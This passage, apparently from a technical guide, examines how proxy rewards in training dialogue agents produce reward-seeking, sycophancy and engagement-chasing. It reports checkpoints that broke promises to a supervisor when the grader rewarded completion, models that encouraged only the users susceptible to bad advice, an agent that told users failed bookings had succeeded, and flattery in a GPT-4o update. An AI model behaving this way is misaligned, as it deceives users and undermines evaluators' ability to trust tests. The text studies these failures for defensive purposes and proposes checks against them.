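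Their test, published in July 2026, separates what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same task. If the first copy behaves less honestly than the second, the model is following the grader.

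Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its work only by using the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
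| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the other when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. A developer who tested only under that condition would have wrongly concluded that the late checkpoint was more honest in general.

The researchers also ran 14 coding tests in which the two sides disagreed about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the models' preference between them changed much less. This suggests that the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to the documents in general.

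Reward hacking may strengthen the broader tendency to follow a grader's preferences. In another open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in a version trained to cheat on coding tests.

The tests mostly involved coding, and the o3 checkpoints were not the released model, so the results don't show how often a chatbot behaves this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) did not find the effect in a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too little variety in it, for the tendency to develop, or it may have absorbed the invented documents less well.

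The o3 results give dialogue developers reason to be cautious about any test that an agent could recognise as one. An agent that is polite and truthful when its prompt mentions an evaluation should also be tested in conversations that look like ordinary use.

### Why such traits spread

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simple version, an update multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight $w$, which is larger for replies with higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If $s$ is 1 for replies with the trait and 0 for the rest, the share of replies with the trait changes by

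$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where the bars denote averages and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with the trait tend to have larger weights.

Suppose 10% of an agent's replies open with "Okay", and these happen to be its warmer replies. The reward model gives warmer replies higher scores, and the word itself doesn't affect the score. If the replies with "Okay" have an average weight of 1.2 and the others have a weight of 1, one update raises their share to 0.12 / 1.02, or 11.8%. After 20 updates with the same weights, it would be 81%. In the paper's simulations, which kept the reward function fixed, traits that were positively correlated with rewarded behaviour became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

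A developer can test whether the word "Okay" itself earns reward by deleting it from a sample of replies and scoring them again with the reward model. If the scores drop, the word was raising them. If they don't, the word is spreading along with something else, and a penalty can remove it without lowering the reward.

Reward-seeking has an extra advantage when training covers many kinds of task. Checking a reservation before confirming it earns reward only in booking tasks, while working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every kind of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) develops a mathematical framework for comparing such advantages, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments,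 including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at first.

This is a problem for developers because varied training is also a standard way to stop an agent from learning tricks that work with only one judge or partner. Repeating the o3 test on models trained with the same amount of computation but different amounts of variety would show how much the trade-off matters in practice.

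### A checklist for a training run

A developer can run these checks on every saved checkpoint, or at least once in each tenth of the training run. The checks need prompts held out from training.

1. Collect human ratings. Show people replies from the current checkpoint and an earlier one, side by side and in random order, and ask which is better. Include some raters who weren't part of the conversation, to catch flattery. Give them the facts they need to check the agent's claims. Researchers have reported that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead raters. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found problems with those experiments and failed to reproduce the result in the one setting it retested, but a rater who can't check an answer can still be wrong about it.
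2. Use a second judge model from a different developer, with no role in the reward, the penalties or the simulated users. A widening gap between the reward and the second judge's score can reveal tricks like those that Gandhi and colleagues' models learned.
3. Count phrases and measure length. For about 1,000 replies, compare the most common opening words, repeated phrases, questions per reply and average length with those of the starting model, and do the same for any written reasoning. A count can't show whether a change is harmful, but it costs almost nothing and would have caught both "Okay" and "galactic" early.
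4. Test the agent with partners it has never met, including simulated users built in a different way and, for negotiators, models from another family. Include some real people before release.
5. Have people read whole transcripts. Half should be random and half should be the highest-scoring ones, where tricks are most likely to appear. Anyone who read a few messages from Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller would have noticed the leaked code.

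The developer should decide before training which results will stop the run, because a bad result is easy to explain away while the reward is still rising. One reasonable rule is to stop if the current checkpoint wins fewer than 86 of 200 human comparisons with the best earlier one. Two equally good checkpoints would give a result that low only about 2% of the time. But over ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly one in five, so it is worth repeating the comparison on new prompts before abandoning the run.

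If people have no preference between the checkpoints but the reward has risen a lot, training is probably wasting money and may be teaching the agent habits that will later do harm. The developer should pause and read transcripts. Some faults, such as confirming bookings the agent hasn't made, should stop a run regardless of average scores. Serious faults should also lead developers to withdraw a model already in use, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

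After stopping, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint, correct the reward and resume training. If the corrected reward includes the second judge's score, that judge is no longer an independent check, and the developer needs another one.

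## Training on the reactions of live users

Users of a deployed agent produce feedback without being asked. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, leave a heart, keep talking or stop, and come back the next day or don't. These reactions cost the developer almost nothing, and they come from the people the agent is for. They are still proxies, because people react for many reasons that have little to do with the quality of the last reply.

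### What each reaction records

Most replies get no explicit reaction. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and help with personal writing. Someone who asks for a train time and gets the right answer may just close the app, so the messages that get hearts are a poor sample of the useful ones.

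Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are biased too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed it, so a model trained to predict thumbs scored wordy answers higher than clarifying questions. In the restaurant example, the agent that asks which branch the customer means would get its thumbs-up for the next reply instead of for the question. Users also tended to give thumbs at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The mix of positive and negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.

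Developers can see after every reply whether the user writes again, but a long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it, that the agent keeps getting a booking wrong, or that the exchange has become harmful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and a user who is already attached to a chatbot may both write romantic messages and stay longer. But a model trained to prolong conversations could earn reward by producing such messages.

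Return visits are closer to what a company wants, but they come hours or weeks later, and a single return has to serve as the score for every reply in the conversation. People also return out of habit, or because the agent didn't solve their problem.

| Signal | How common | Delay | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | About 0.1% of messages on Meta AI | Usually none | Emotional conversations and goodbyes |
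| Thumbs | Only when a user chooses to react | Often waits for the final answer | Concrete answers, thanks and flattery |
| Another message | Observable for every reply | Minutes | Unsolved problems and attachment |
| Return visit | Observable for every user | Hours to weeks | Habit and need, and hard to trace to one reply |

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because heart reactions correlated with retention. They compared how often people reacted on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up, and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%.

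They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns. The training set had a million examples, with hearts overrepresented at 10% to provide enough of them for training. They tested the predictor on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to earn hearts. Each version's average predicted score over the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users had tried that version.

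The researchers then used the predictor as a reward. For each prompt, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters wrote four replies, and training favoured the one with the highest reward, minus a KL penalty. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then tested each on at least a million prompts from live users.

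| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Violations in a safety test | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

At a rate of 0.1%, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts, so the two trained versions received roughly 97 and 280 more per million. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The larger gain is much easier to distinguish from chance, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

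Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. On the Bradley-Terry scale used to train the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would be expected to prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. The version with the smaller weight therefore lost little helpfulness, although it broke the safety rules about as often as the other.

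### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The predictor learned this pattern correctly, but training then favored replies that said goodbye, as if goodbyes made users happy. When one user greeted the chatbot in the middle of a conversation, the original model asked how they were, while a version trained for hearts said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye in reply after reply. Both trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

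The goodbyes explain very little of the gain. If a "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues noticed in the replies and measured with a separate sentiment classifier. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Banning the word "bye" would remove the most visible fault but leave most of the effect of training on hearts.

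The predictor remained accurate. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, both within the margins of error of the live results. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models had exploited a small judge's errors. Meta's users did leave more hearts, so a more accurate predictor of hearts wouldn't have solved the problem.

The extra hearts also wouldn't do much for retention. The average message has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, and the 28% gain raises this by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the relationship that Han and colleagues measured implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Their data give some reason to think that people who leave many hearts like the chatbot, but hardly any reason to expect that more hearts will bring people back.

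### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure with live feedback, an update to GPT-4o, was harder to spot than repeated goodbyes. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

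The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Cheng and colleagues' participants showed the same preference when they rated flattering advice more highly. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. That reward therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

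Before the launch, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It decided to launch the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test couldn't have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured the same kind of user approval that the model had just been trained to win.

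By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to:

- block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results are good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
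- let volunteers try some updates before release
- announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report. They write that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

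The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. The Times also reports that chief executive Sam Altman had described the version OpenAI went back to, from late March, as too sycophantic. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but the restored model had been produced by much the same process.

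### Learning which users to manipulate

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using a method related to DPO that learns from individual replies labelled thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of pairs of replies.

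In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% were in the second group, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, because this earned the most reward. Among 100 users, giving everyone sensible advice earns 98 thumbs-up, encouraging everyone earns two, and telling the groups apart earns 100. The average is only about 2% higher than with sensible advice for everyone, and a reader of typical conversations would see nothing wrong.

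In another setting, the agent was supposed to book travel, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the agent learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the training mix, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the agent stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip, which the judge was less likely to flag. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained therapy agent did no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

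No real users took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that a model can learn to find users who reward bad behaviour, if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common those users are. The simulated users also came with descriptions of their character, which would make them easier to identify than a new user, although a chatbot with a memory of past conversations may have a lot of information about its users.

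### Deception that wins an audience

A model can also become less honest even when nobody rewards dishonesty directly. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the reward was an audience's choice between two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who chose between sales pitches for a product, statements by a political candidate or social media posts about a news story. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, then learned from the messages that the majority preferred. In the method shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

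| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In five of the six rows, the trained model made more false or misleading claims, despite instructions to be truthful. In one sales pitch, it said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

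The size of the effect varies a lot. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. The version with the 6.3-point gain had 5.7% more misrepresentation. The 14.0% is the change from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table, which is about three or four extra pitches if the model wrote one for each of the 1,024 test products. The effect was much stronger for Qwen on social media, where it wrote roughly 17 false posts before training and 49 after. Qwen also had the largest gain in popularity there, with a win rate of 57.5%. Llama, however, became both more popular and more accurate on social media. Training on an audience's choices can therefore encourage deception, but this experiment doesn't show that it always does.

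El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in appeal carried over from simulated customers to real ones. A customer comparing two pitches usually can't check what the watch case is made of, so a seller who adds an attractive false detail faces no penalty until the watch arrives.

### Engagement as an open target

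Some developers now say they train for engagement, meaning how often and how much people use a product. Nie and colleagues state this goal for Meta's characters and measure engagement in two ways. Breadth is how regularly the average user engages during a week. Depth is the amount of engagement among users who engage at all, so it can rise when people leave. If three users send 20, 10 and 3 messages, the average is 11, but if the third user leaves, the average rises to 15. Reporting breadth as well guards against this, just as reporting the deal rate does for a negotiator's surplus share.

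Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised both measures in live tests, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. The exception, version 12, was over-optimised. A reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

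Nie and colleagues concluded that their predictors of thumbs ratings and continued conversation were too easy to exploit as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They used the predictors only as extra scores when selecting replies for likelihood training. The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. This prevents some kinds of exploitation, but it still trains the model to be engaging.

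Meta has also tried to predict return visits before releasing a model. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would start a new session within six hours, and compared its scores with live tests of a Meta assistant. The classifier confidently predicted the wrong direction in only 8 of 286 mostly early comparisons, but in 31 of 113 later ones. All 31 errors came from comparisons between models that differed in general capability. A formula that also accounted for this difference and a few other facts made no such errors in the later comparisons. Meta's 0.95 correlation for hearts also calls for caution, because a predictor that worked for ten past models may fail when the next one differs in a new way.

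Return visits are also a weak training signal. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, found that predicted returns barely distinguished one candidate reply from another. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict 39 things users might do next, such as gaining an insight, complaining or coming back (*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, 2026). They tried different mixtures of these predictions as rewards in simulated conversations. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the predicted gain in retention from their preferred mixture of 26 signals, so a developer who looked only at retention could hardly have told that mixture from plain flattery. Rewarding long messages from users increased signs of distress.

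In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a model trained on the mixture raised the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 points. Users also expressed more insight and more positive feelings. They agreed with the chatbot more often, which could reflect better advice or more flattery. Zhu and colleagues argue that people must return to benefit from the chatbot, and they cite research linking more use of Ash to improvement in depression. But their test didn't measure symptoms, so it doesn't show whether the mixture improved users' mental health.

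Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that a user is doing well.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and told the Times that it tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, after users had complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. The report doesn't say that anyone used this business goal as a training reward, but such a goal still affects which model a company chooses to release. Advertising adds to the pressure because more conversations give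 OpenAI more chances to show ads. *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, a page for marketers, explains that OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation.

The law gives developers a lot of freedom. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't prohibit training a chatbot to get users to return.

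### Using live feedback with limits

Still, developers have good reasons to keep listening to users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and as Han and colleagues point out, their priorities may differ from users'. Psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot should remind people that it isn't a professional. Users also make requests that no annotator would think of. The yes-or-no form of their reactions isn't a serious obstacle either. When Han and colleagues trained a reward model on separate good and bad replies instead of matched pairs, its accuracy dropped by only about 3%.

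Some of the benefit comes from the conversations themselves, not users' reactions to them. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from older versions' conversations. Training on the newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. A developer can collect such prompts and have annotators or a judge model score the replies, without rewarding the model for a thumbs-up.

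If the reactions do go into the reward, Han and colleagues suggest counting them only for replies that a helpfulness model rates highly. Suppose a user writes "Hi!" and the program has two candidate replies. A goodbye scores 0.05 for hearts and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a warm greeting scores 0.03 and 0.8. The program would pick the goodbye if it chose by hearts alone, but a minimum helpfulness of 0.6 would rule it out. If the user had written "Thanks, good night", the goodbye would be helpful and could meet the minimum. Han and colleagues didn't test this method. It should stop misplaced goodbyes, but it would only stop flattery if the helpfulness model gave flattery low scores, which it may not do because annotators like flattery too.

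Developers can also test for specific tricks that keep people talking. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a judge model a list of them, including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and requests to report back later. If the number of tricks detected rose from one checkpoint to the next, that would be a reason to stop training, even if return visits were also rising.

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to serve users' well-being. It recommends that developers judge a user's conversations as a whole and keep support, truthfulness and the user's independence as separate targets. Its example is someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a possible romance. Telling them not to overthink it may be a good answer once, but rewarding each comforting reply would encourage the model to give that answer every time.

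Checks on users have to include unusual users. If 2% of users are being manipulated, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing them all, and reducing that chance below 5% takes a sample of about 150. Developers should therefore also read conversations from the heaviest users and from people who mention distress, with their consent and with identifying details removed. Thumbs-down reactions are useful for these checks even if they aren't part of the reward, because OpenAI notes that they usually mean something went wrong.
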